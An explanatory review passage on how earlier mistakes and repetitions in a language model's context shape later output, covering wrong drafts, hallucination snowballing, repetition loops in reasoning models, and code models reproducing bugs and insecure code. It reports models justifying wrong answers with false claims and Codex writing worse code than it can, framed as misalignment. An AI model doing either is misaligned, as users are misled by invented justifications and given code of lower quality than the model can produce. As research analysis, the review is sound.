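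Each model then made 16 attempts at every problem, both without a draft and with one or two wrong drafts. When there was a draft, the model was instructed to check it step by step, give a verdict on it and then write a solution. Wrong drafts typically lowered accuracy on the mathematics sets by 10 to 20 percentage points. On the Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 78% to 42% with one wrong draft. Qwen3-32B's fell from 78% to 43% with one and to 25% with two. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on one competition set rose from 22% to 27% with two wrong drafts.

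The instructions to check a draft may confound the comparison, because the clean-slate prompt doesn't contain them. But Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally improved accuracy, so checking a draft is unlikely to be harmful in itself. However, a model given a correct draft can also succeed just by reusing its answer.

To see whether new solutions resembled the drafts, the researchers used the Game of 24. A player must make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13, using each number exactly once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches meet. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into another, where each change adds, removes or relabels one node.

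In an invented example with the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, the draft is 8 × 2 + 6 + 4, which equals 26. The other two attempts reach 24.

```
   Draft (26)           Attempt A (24)         Attempt B (24)

        +                     +                      ÷
       / \                   / \                   /   \
      +   4                 +   4                 ×     −
     / \                   / \                   / \   / \
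    ×   6                 ×   8                 8   6 4   2
   / \                   / \
  8   2                 6   2
```

Attempt A has the same shape and operations as the draft, with the 6 and the 8 swapped. Its distance from the draft is 2, because only those two nodes need relabelling. Attempt B multiplies 8 by 6 and divides by 4 − 2. Turning the draft into this tree takes six changes: removing one plus sign, inserting a minus sign above the last two numbers, changing the top operation to division and relabelling three of the numbers.

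Cheng and colleagues measured how far models' solutions were from a wrong draft, both when the models had read the draft and when the same models had worked without one. On average, the solutions were closer to the draft when the models had read it. The pattern was similar with two drafts. The paper shows the distances only in graphs. The researchers conclude that the models follow the draft's faulty calculation rather than merely imitating its wording.

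The distances better support a weaker claim, that the draft influences the structure of the next attempt. Attempt A is close to a wrong draft and still correct, so closeness isn't an error, and the instructions allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft. The same average distance could also come from many loosely similar solutions or from a few exact copies. If a fifth of the solutions repeated the draft exactly and the rest were six changes away, the average would drop from 6 to 4.8 without any partial resemblance. But exact copies of drafts the model had accepted can't fully explain the resemblance, because it generally remained when the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

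### False claims in defence of a wrong answer

Errors can also lead to further errors within a single answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working them out. A third were about whether a number is prime. Others were about whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a series of one-way flights connected two cities.

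The models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%, and they always then justified the wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 claimed that the prime number 9,677 wasn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing, a hallucination being a false statement that a model presents as fact. When asked separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had made in its explanations, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These figures are averages over the three types of question. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 37% for false factors to 97% for faulty flight routes. Its average should be about 66%, because the paper gives 98 out of 153 senator claims as 68.6% instead of 64.1%.

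All of the claims in this second test were false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would seem to recognise many of them as false. ChatGPT's low score on factors suggests that it wasn't answering "no" every time. But without a matching set of true claims, we can't tell how much of its score came from recognising errors and how much from a tendency to answer "no".

A snowballed claim is a new false statement that supports an earlier wrong answer, rather than a copy of the first mistake or a correct step from a wrong value. For example, once a model has answered that a prime number isn't prime, any factorisation it offers must be false. It can avoid a second false statement only by withdrawing the first or leaving it unexplained. So the experiment shows that a wrong answer can lead to false supporting claims, but not that it makes the model less reliable on anything else.

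The finding held up in later tests. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added Llama 2 70B, which rejected 94% of its own false claims. When they repeated the original tests in March 2024, GPT-4 was wrong on 76% of the questions and rejected 93% of its false claims. GPT-3.5, the model behind the ChatGPT results, was wrong on 89% and rejected 91%. The 91% figure may be too low, because one table lists 371 wrong senator answers and another lists 471. It would be about 98% with 371, which matches the stated error rate.

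Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced their error rates on the original questions to 9% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4. But when the researchers combined three such problems into one question, both models were again wrong more than half the time, even when reasoning step by step. In over 65% of those cases, they supported the wrong answer with claims they identified as false when asked about them separately.

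### Errors on something new

If mistakes raise a model's error rate in general, a mistake on one task should make the model worse at another. The ledger tests this indirectly, because each answer combines several tasks. With irrelevant text before every message, most of the counts in the history were wrong. If any kind of error made the model less accurate in general, the model should also have made more mistakes in the codes and sums.

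Serval found no clear sign of this. On one machine, the error rate for codes and sums was 0.75 times the rate without the irrelevant text (95% interval 0.49 to 1.2). On the other, it was 0.96 times (0.59 to 1.6). A moderate increase is still possible, particularly on the second machine. The comparison was designed to study the added text rather than self-conditioning, and the wrong counts usually continued to rise by one, so the history may have looked quite orderly. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that any wrong answer in the context makes everything else worse.

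The running-total task remains the better evidence that earlier mistakes raise the error rate through more than copying. Sinha and colleagues asked for a new total at turn 100, so a model couldn't fail merely by repeating an old answer to the same question. Yet they found more errors when more of the earlier totals were wrong.

Some copying could still be involved. The user draws from 100 words with repeats allowed, so there is a 63% chance that the word at turn 100 has come up before. If the earlier total for that word was wrong, the model might repeat the same wrong change instead of looking up the number in the dictionary. Turn accuracy doesn't distinguish this from any other wrong update. Comparing turn accuracy on repeated and new words would separate them, since the model can't copy an earlier mistake about a word that is new to the conversation.

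## How does one repetition make the next more likely?

Copying is easiest to study when a model copies whole sentences. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a small model a passage about a lunar crater to continue. The model wrote one sentence about the crater's age, then "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". It repeated that second sentence for the rest of the text.

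The researchers used greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. This makes loops more likely because the most probable token can still have a low probability. Suppose the token that would start a repeat of the last sentence has a 5% probability, and every other token has less than 4%. Greedy decoding would choose that token every time, whereas random sampling would choose it about one time in twenty.

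If a model used only the last few words, a loop under greedy decoding would never end, because the same words would always lead to the same next word. Modern models use the whole context, which gets longer with each copy of the repeated sentence, so the probability of another copy can change. If it fell far enough, the loop would end, but in practice it usually rises.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave the first widely read account of this effect in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition. This was true of both long and short phrases, and even of phrases chosen at random. They called the effect a positive feedback loop.

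They also had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens and counted how many continuations ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Some of the methods they compared draw tokens at random after adjusting the probabilities with a set temperature, T. These methods raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, 0.5 turns a 60–40 choice into about 69–31, and temperatures close to 0 give nearly the same result as greedy decoding.

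| How the program chose tokens | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| Random draw from the 40 likeliest tokens, T = 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Random draw, T = 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Random draw, T = 1 | 0.22% |
| Human-written text | 0.28% |

Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. It also produced many loops, because the model assigns looping text a very high probability. The loops therefore don't come only from greedy decoding choosing each token without looking ahead. The average probability per token (a geometric mean) was about 67% for greedy text and 8% for human text. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that human writing is rarely the most predictable text because people avoid stating the obvious. But more randomness didn't fully solve the problem, since drawing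 from all tokens at T = 1 often produced incoherent text.

### Measuring the effect of each copy

Xu and colleagues measured the feedback by repeating a sentence 100 times, feeding the result to a language model and recording the probability of every token in every copy. For "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. They used a model with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, and tested it on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens.

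They calculated three measures, counting the original sentence as copy 0:

- Average token probability (TP) is the mean probability of the tokens in copy n.
- Rate of increased probability (IP) is the share of tokens that are more probable in copy n than in copy 0.
- Winner rate (WR) is the share of tokens that are more probable than in copy 0 and are also the most probable token at their position.

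Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability in copy 0 | Probability in copy 1 | Most probable token in copy 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 0.20 | no |
| love | 0.10 | 0.60 | yes |
| oranges | 0.05 | 0.40 | yes |
| . | 0.90 | 0.85 | yes |

TP rises from 0.27 to 0.51. IP is 75%, because three of the four tokens became more probable, and WR is 50%, because the full stop became slightly less probable. Greedy decoding repeats a sentence exactly only if every token in it is the top choice, so it would not repeat this sentence yet, because "I" is not the most probable first token for the next one.

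In the real experiment, IP was above 90% after a single repetition for all three kinds of sentence. All three measures kept rising with further copies until they levelled off.

The first copy had no text before it, so some of the initial increase for Wikipedia sentences could come from having any earlier sentence on the same subject, not specifically a copy. But random tokens also became more probable, and they have no subject.

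In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated "Answer is A" in the context of LLaMA-7B, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating a sentence ten times also greatly increased its probability in all the other models they tested, which had up to 65 billion parameters.

Repetition can have this effect even when only part of a sentence repeats. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a random sequence fixed and replaced all the others with new random tokens in each copy. Within several repetitions, the probability of the second fixed token rose from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them. The distance between separated tokens made little difference.

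### Why likelier sentences are reinforced more

Xu and colleagues divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability. The higher a group's initial probability, the higher its average token probability and winner rate became. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to loops, because it produces sentences made of high-probability tokens, which repetition reinforces most.

Part of the difference may be arithmetic. Suppose one repetition multiplies a token's odds (its probability divided by the probability of getting a different token) by 20. A token that starts at 30% then rises to 90%, while one that starts at 1% rises only to 17%. The first token is now almost certainly the top choice, and the second probably isn't.

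But this doesn't explain why the less likely sentences levelled off at a lower probability. If each copy kept multiplying the odds by 20, the token that started at 1% would reach 99% after three copies. Xu and colleagues leave the deeper cause open. The lower ceiling may be specific to small models, since Yan and colleagues found that even random tokens approached a probability of 1. They suggest that the difference comes from the size of the models and their training data, although they misstate the earlier model's size as 150 million parameters instead of 750 million.

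### When escape becomes unlikely

This feedback can keep a model repeating a sentence forever, even when the program draws tokens at random, as the following invented example shows. After each sentence, the model either repeats it or moves on. With one copy in the context, the chance of another is 5%, and each further copy triples the odds. The last column gives the chance that the model never stops repeating the sentence.

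| Copies in the context | Chance of another copy | Chance of never escaping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 14% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 14% |
| 4 | 59% | 42% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 6 | 93% | 89% |
| 7 | 97% | 96% |
| 8 | 99% | 99% |

After one copy, the model is almost certain to stop repeating, but after six it is unlikely to stop. The chance of going from one copy to eight is about one in a thousand. That chance would be less than one in a billion if the probability of another copy stayed at its initial 5%.

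In this example, the chance of another copy approaches 100%. If it levelled off at 95% instead, a model sampling at random would write 19 more copies on average before the loop ended. Greedy decoding could still repeat forever, because each repeated token only has to remain the most probable one.

This may also explain some of the negative results in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, the 2019 paper that questioned whether a model's own output harms what it writes next. The paper found that a model could write good text even after a repetitive opening. Xu and colleagues point out that the experiment picked each word by a random draw. Once a draw picks a different word, the sentence so far no longer matches the earlier copies, and the model has less to copy.

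### Reinforcement in ordinary output

In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, the researchers put the repetitions into the context themselves. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, instead measured reinforcement in text that GPT-2 XL produced on its own. They looked at n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram counts as reinforced if it has appeared before and its average token probability is higher than it was the last time. Their measure is

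SRₙ = number of reinforced n-grams / number of all n-grams in the text

| Method | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.12% | 43.16% | 39.80% | 37.82% |
| Random draw from the 5 likeliest tokens | 23.71% | 10.83% | 6.88% | 4.81% |
| Random draw from the likeliest tokens covering 95% of the probability | 17.62% | 5.01% | 2.92% | 1.71% |

With greedy decoding, more than a third of all four-token sequences were reinforced repeats. Zhu and colleagues conclude that random sampling effectively reduces self-reinforcement. But their measure is a share of all sequences, including those that appear only once, so it also falls when a text contains fewer repeats. The table therefore can't show whether random sampling makes a repeat less likely to be reinforced. To find out, the researchers would have to divide by the number of repeated sequences instead.

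The figures for single tokens are also hard to interpret because words like "the" recur in any text, and about half of these recurrences would be more probable than the previous one even without reinforcement. Longer sequences recur less often by chance, so the columns for three and four tokens are more informative.

*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) tracked token probabilities over the first ten cycles of loops under greedy decoding. Some loops arose naturally, and the researchers set up others through the prompt. In both cases, the tokens in the loop became more probable, and entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, fell to a low level.

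### Loops in long reasoning

The GPT-2 figures are now mainly of historical interest, and some later chat models rarely loop. But loops returned with thinking models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open thinking models on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. They generated 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times. The table gives the results for greedy decoding, with a stricter threshold of 60 repeats for comparison:

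| Model | At least 20 repeats | At least 60 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

The threshold has to be high because mathematical reasoning contains a lot of harmless repetition. When the researchers counted any 10-gram that appeared ten times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. They read answers that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, for example because the model needed the same expression several times.

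Looping became less common in all nine models as the temperature rose, and it largely disappeared at high temperatures. This is one reason developers often advise against running thinking models at low temperatures. But even at high temperatures, the two OpenThinker3 models produced much longer answers than QwQ-32B, the model whose answers they were trained on.

Harder problems usually led to more loops. Pipis and colleagues compared 20 easy and 20 hard problems, sorted by the model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 13% of its answers to the easy problems and 51% to the hard ones. The two Phi-4 models instead looped more often on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then kept repeating sentences that announced it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

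Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops. Some require long calculations, such as square roots and long division. Others are puzzles with many dependent steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi, or logical paradoxes. The researchers distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. Here are some of their results:

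| Model | All loops, AIME 2025 | Numerical loops, new problems | Statement loops, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.67% | 17.14% | 44.86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 26.43% | 4.29% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.33% | 13.71% | 8.72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (non-thinking) | 0% | 24.76% | 0.57% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 3.33% | 11.00% | 1.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 0% | 5.00% | 0.29% |
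| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 0% | 4.43% | 0.29% |

Looping rates depend on how researchers run the model and what they count. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in about half of its AIME answers in one study and in 7% in the other. The lower figure comes from AIME 2025 alone, with different decoding settings. These rates vary too much for us to use a single figure for how often a model loops in normal use. The proprietary models in the table are from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

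Statement loops occurred mostly in thinking models, while numerical loops occurred in all kinds of models and continued at a temperature of 1. However, repeated digits can be correct. The decimal expansion of 1/7 is 0.142857142857..., so unless the researchers excluded such cases, some of the numerical loops may be correct long divisions. Loops in the digits of irrational square roots are always mistakes, because those digits never settle into a repeating pattern.

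Models often repeat an idea in different words before they repeat themselves word for word. In one problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair up twelve letters and put each pair in alphabetical order. It explained in several different ways that each word consists of two letters in order, then kept writing nearly identical sentences. Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped a model's sentences by its internal activity. The model cycled through the same groups before its wording began to repeat. Counting repeated n-grams misses this earlier stage, so it probably underestimates how much reasoning is circular.

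Duan and colleagues report a sudden jump in the model's confidence at the start of a loop, while Pipis and colleagues found that the probabilities looked fairly normal at first and rose towards 1 as the loop continued. These findings may be compatible. In the invented example above, the chance of another copy rises from 5% to 99% within eight copies. For a 20-token sentence, that is only 160 tokens, which would look sudden in an answer of 30,000 tokens.

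### Loops without reinforcement

Some loops start without reinforcement. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on walks through a network with one fork of five branches. At the fork, the walks in the training data took the correct branch 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. The model had trouble learning which branch was correct. If it can't tell them apart at all, its best prediction is to divide the 70% equally, giving each branch 14%. Going back is then the most probable move, at 30%, and greedy decoding chooses it every time the walk reaches the fork.

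The trained model often looped between the start and the fork. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy runs, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. But the probability of going back didn't rise over repeated visits, and in this version of the task it generally fell. The loop came from a stable bias toward an easy move rather than from the earlier repetitions.

Reinforcement makes such loops harder to leave. When one in a thousand training walks was a loop, the probability of going back did rise towards 1 as a run continued. This fits with *Repetition In Repetition Out*, in which Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found that looping correlates strongly with repetition in the training data.

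A loop in a finished transcript therefore doesn't show that each copy caused the next. We also need to know whether the probability of the repeated text rose. That probability rose in the two OpenThinker3 transcripts that Pipis and colleagues examined closely, but the high looping rates in their table could come from either mechanism or both.

### Repetition and error

In both loops and self-conditioning, a model's earlier output makes more output of the same kind more likely. Pipis and colleagues describe the rising confidence in a loop as an instance of self-conditioning. But self-conditioning in the running-total task involves errors, and a repeated sentence can be true. In the letter problem, the model repeats that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order, which is true. The answer fails because the model never gets to the next step.

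Repetition also reinforces text whether or not it is true or even meaningful, as the experiments with random tokens show. So we expect correct text to be reinforced as much as incorrect text. Repetition makes a particular piece of text more likely, whereas the running-total task requires a new number at each turn.

Reinforcement could more easily explain repeated mistakes in format. For example, Qwen3-8B often wrote out the whole sum instead of just the total. The numbers in these sums change from turn to turn, but the plus and equals signs stay the same. Yan and colleagues found that even two fixed tokens among changing ones reinforce each other, so a few answers written as sums might make the next one more likely. No one appears to have tested this on the running-total task.

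A model can also loop by repeating an error. In another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the four digits in even positions must add up to 18. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. The model wrote that this was a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake about five more times.

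When QwQ-32B continued from the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake in all five greedy runs. With random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, it did so in 50 of 50 runs, compared with 19 of 50 for OpenThinker3-1.5B. In the original answer, OpenThinker3-1.5B eventually got past this mistake but got stuck again later, while listing sets of three digits. When QwQ-32B took over there, it got stuck in the same loop in all five greedy runs.

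Pipis and colleagues suggest that the confused reasoning already in the context may have affected QwQ-32B. But the second handover also came at a different step of the problem and right after several nearly identical lines. Giving QwQ-32B the same step with a clean history would show whether the earlier confusion was the cause.

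## Do code models write more bugs after buggy code?

Researchers have asked three different questions about language models and buggy code, and people often cite the answers as evidence for a single claim. The tests differ in where the bug is and in what counts as a failure:

| Question | Where is the bug? | What counts as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model write new bugs after unrelated ones? | In other functions that the model has read | The new function is wrong |
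| Can it work around a bug in code it has to continue? | In the unfinished function itself | The finished function is wrong |
| Does it reproduce a known bug? | In an old version of the line it has to write | The new line matches the old bug |

A code model would show something like the self-conditioning in the running-total task only if it wrote new bugs after unrelated ones. When a model fails to work around a bug, the failure may just be the original error carried forward, and a model can reproduce a known bug without a bug in its context. In most of these tests, people rather than the model wrote the bugs in the context.

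### Subtle bugs in earlier functions

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models for writing code. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, each with a description of what a function should do and tests that check the finished function.

For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as counting one step too many or mistyping a single character. These programs often ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer. Each prompt then contained three example problems with solutions, either all correct or all subtly wrong, followed by a different problem to solve. The researchers tested the model on 158 problems and compared the results with those from prompts without any examples.

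Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and that the gap grew with model size. They show the pass rates only in graphs, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The model did slightly better when a comment told it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. The models also fell short of their best code when they were given no solved problems, so part of the gap probably comes from correct examples helping.

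The design rules out several other explanations. A subtle bug changes only a few characters, so both kinds of prompt are about the same length. The new function doesn't use the old ones, so it can't inherit a wrong value from them. The prompt contains no wrong answer to the new problem for the model to copy, though the model could repeat a type of mistake, such as counting one step too many. Pass rates don't distinguish that kind of repetition from a general rise in errors.

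Chen and colleagues treat the result as an example of misalignment, which they define as a model doing something other than what the user wants when it is able to do what the user wants. They doubt that the buggy code simply confused the models by being unfamiliar, because public code contains many bugs like these.

The gap can widen with model size even if buggy examples reduce every model's success rate by the same proportion. Suppose a small model solves 5% of problems after correct examples and 4% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 50% and 40%. The large model's gap is ten times as wide, but both models solve a fifth fewer problems after buggy examples. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that the larger Codex models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples.

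### Continuing from a flipped operator

A bug in the function a model is completing has a more direct effect, because it stays in the finished program. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, took correct solutions to HumanEval problems and changed one operator into its opposite, such as plus into minus. They cut each solution off after the change and had a model write the rest. They kept only cases where the change made the original solution fail a test, which left a set of 1,896 unfinished programs called buggy-HumanEval.

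Here is a simplified example. The function should report whether a bank balance ever drops below zero:

```
total = 0
for amount in changes:
    total -= amount      # should be +=
    # the model continues from here
    if total < 0:
        return True
return False
```

With deposits of 1 and 2, the total goes to −1 and the function wrongly reports an overdraft. The last three lines would be correct if the operator were correct. A model that detected the flipped sign could still make the program work by checking for `total > 0` instead.

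Dinh and colleagues measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If c out of n sampled programs pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. For k = 1 this is just c / n. The researchers sampled 100 completions of each unfinished program and averaged the results within each problem before averaging across problems. These are the pass@1 scores:

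| Model | After correct partial code | After buggy partial code | With no partial code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

A model could score zero on this test without making any new mistake, so these low scores don't necessarily show a collapse in ability. The researchers selected programs whose original ending fails after the flipped operator, which means a model that writes that same ending fails too. Most of the failures seem to have happened this way. Dinh and colleagues inspected the larger CodeGen model's failures and found that in 90% of cases its common completions hadn't changed in response to the bug.

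The models did even worse with buggy partial code than with none, but this doesn't show a loss of ability either. A model given only the description can write its own first lines, while a model given buggy code had to keep those lines and could only add to the end.

Another result in the paper supports this reading. The researchers ran the finished programs through a repair tool designed for simple flaws such as wrong operators. The smaller CodeGen model then scored 22.5% on programs that began with buggy code and 22.2% on those that began with correct code. The larger one scored 23.6% and 27.7%. The tool evidently broke many correct programs, since the scores after correct code had been 43.0% and 54.9% without it. But once the tool had a chance to fix the operator, starting from buggy rather than correct code made little difference. The gap between the two should have remained wide if the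 original bug had caused many new ones.

The gap remained wide on a second dataset, buggy-FixEval, which uses real bugs from programming contest entries. Even with the repair tool, the larger CodeGen model scored 4.7% after buggy code, compared with 19.4% after correct code. The tool may have missed these more complicated bugs, or the model may have added new ones.

Newer models also have trouble with faulty code when they are free to change it. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tests code that worked in one place but is wrong in the program a developer has moved it to, for example because a name no longer matches. GPT-4o produced a correct result in 53.2% of cases when it adapted the faulty code, and in 68.7% when it completed the code with the faulty parts removed. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 53.2% and 71.1%. Both models could have deleted the faulty lines and started again, so they must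 often have failed to notice or correct what was wrong.

### Old bugs that come back

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether models write the same bugs that programmers had written. They used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects and their fixes. For each bug, they gave the model only the code before the faulty line, then compared the model's next line with both the faulty line and the corrected one.

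| Model | Identical to the old bug | Identical to the fix | Share of "buggy" lines identical to the old bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 27.7% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 22.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 12.3% | 38.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 7.7% | 10.4% | 28.6% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 23.5% |
| CodeGen 350M | 4.8% | 5.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.3% | 6.2% | 15.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the average of the last column as 44.44%, but the mean of the seven percentages is about 37%, and pooling all the buggy lines gives about 40%. The column is also less reliable than the exact matches. The researchers couldn't run single lines, so they counted a line as buggy if its wording was closer to the old bug than to the fix. A correct line with unusual wording could therefore be counted as buggy.

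Six of the seven models reproduced the fix more often than the bug, although the paper's title suggests that models prefer the bugs. The exception was GPT-4o, which reproduced the bug 152 times and the fix 151 times.

More importantly for self-conditioning, the old bug was in the line that the model had to write, not in the context. Either the models had learned the faulty version in training, or they made the same natural mistake as the programmer. For comparison, Guo and colleagues had the models complete ordinary lines from the same projects. Across all seven models, 27% of these completions matched the real line exactly. On the lines with a history of bugs, 24% matched either the bug or the fix. So the models predicted the project's text about as often in both cases, but the lines with a history of bugs had existed in two versions, and the models often produced the buggy one.

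Memorised bugs are probably only part of the explanation. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) checked whether 16,899 one-line Java bugs and their fixes appeared in a large public collection of code used to train the models. They found neither the bug nor the fix for 67% of the pairs. The models still reproduced the bug more often than the fix in these pairs, and did so even more often when the collection contained only the bug. The 3-, 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2 behaved similarly.

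Earlier studies had found a similar preference. According to Al-Kaswan and colleagues, *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse and colleagues, 2023) found Codex almost twice as likely to write the bug as the fix. Jesse and colleagues also found that good comments in the preceding code led to fewer of these bugs. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a study of security flaws in C and C++ in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, reproduced the flawed code about 33% of the time and the fix 25% of the time.

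These rates don't measure how often models write bugs in general, because the researchers chose places where a programmer had made a mistake that nobody caught immediately. In such places, the wrong line probably looks natural.

### Trying again after failed solutions

*Pigeonholing* tests what happens when a user asks for the same program again after the model has failed to write it. The paper tests GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy on the next turn fell by an average of 36% when the context contained five earlier turns with a wrong solution from the model, and by 45% when the user suggested a wrong solution instead.

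The researchers had each model try 511 problems, then selected 50 that it failed on its first attempt. The comparison is fair because each model tried the same 50 problems with and without the wrong solutions. But each model was already unreliable on these problems, and the wrong solutions might reduce its accuracy less on problems it normally solves. The selection also makes each model's accuracy without the wrong solutions unrepresentative. If a model solved 30% of its 50 problems in a fresh conversation, a relative fall of 36% would reduce that to about 19%.

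On the other hand, the selection resembles real use, since people usually ask again after a failed attempt. The wrong solution was also realistic, because it was the model's own most common mistake. But as in the study's other tests, the user never pointed out the mistake, as a real user often would, such as by passing on an error message.

As in the multiple-choice tests, the problem stays the same, so copying alone could explain the lower score. The study also found that models repeat correct solutions. For five problems, the researchers put a correct but unusual program in the context, such as one that looks up the answer in a table of all possible answers instead of computing it. Without this program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs in 50 attempts at each of the first three problems. After five turns with it, the model wrote the same program in all 50 attempts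 at each problem. Across all the models and problems, about 20% of the answers matched the program in the context.

### Insecure code in a project

Coding agents choose which of a project's files to read, so their context can fill up with other people's mistakes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether insecure code in a project leads agents to write more insecure code.

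For their main test, they took 20 places in five open-source C and C++ projects where a memory-safety bug, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, had once occurred. They deleted the code there and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description that didn't mention security. Each project contained similar code elsewhere, which had the necessary safety checks in one version of the project and lacked them in the other. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and didn't crash on an input known to trigger the old bug.

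All five agents used recent models, and all had lower success rates when the similar code was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The other models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3.

But this test has no neutral condition, because the agents needed the surrounding code to do the task. The difference therefore combines the harm from insecure code with the help from secure code. To separate the two effects, a second test had three of the agents build web applications, either in an empty project or next to up to five finished applications that the new one didn't need. Compared with the empty project, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4.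 More than half of the difference therefore came from the help of secure applications.

The harm in this second test is small, so chance may have contributed. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition, so the 2.1-point drop for Claude Opus 5 amounts to about six attempts. However, all three agents did worse.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether insecure code makes agents less careful in general. They gave the agents neighbouring applications with types of security flaw that couldn't occur in the new application. This produced only small and inconsistent changes, even when the researchers told the agents to follow the style of the existing code. In another test, the neighbouring applications had only one type of flaw, and that type became more common in the new code, with little consistent change in the others.

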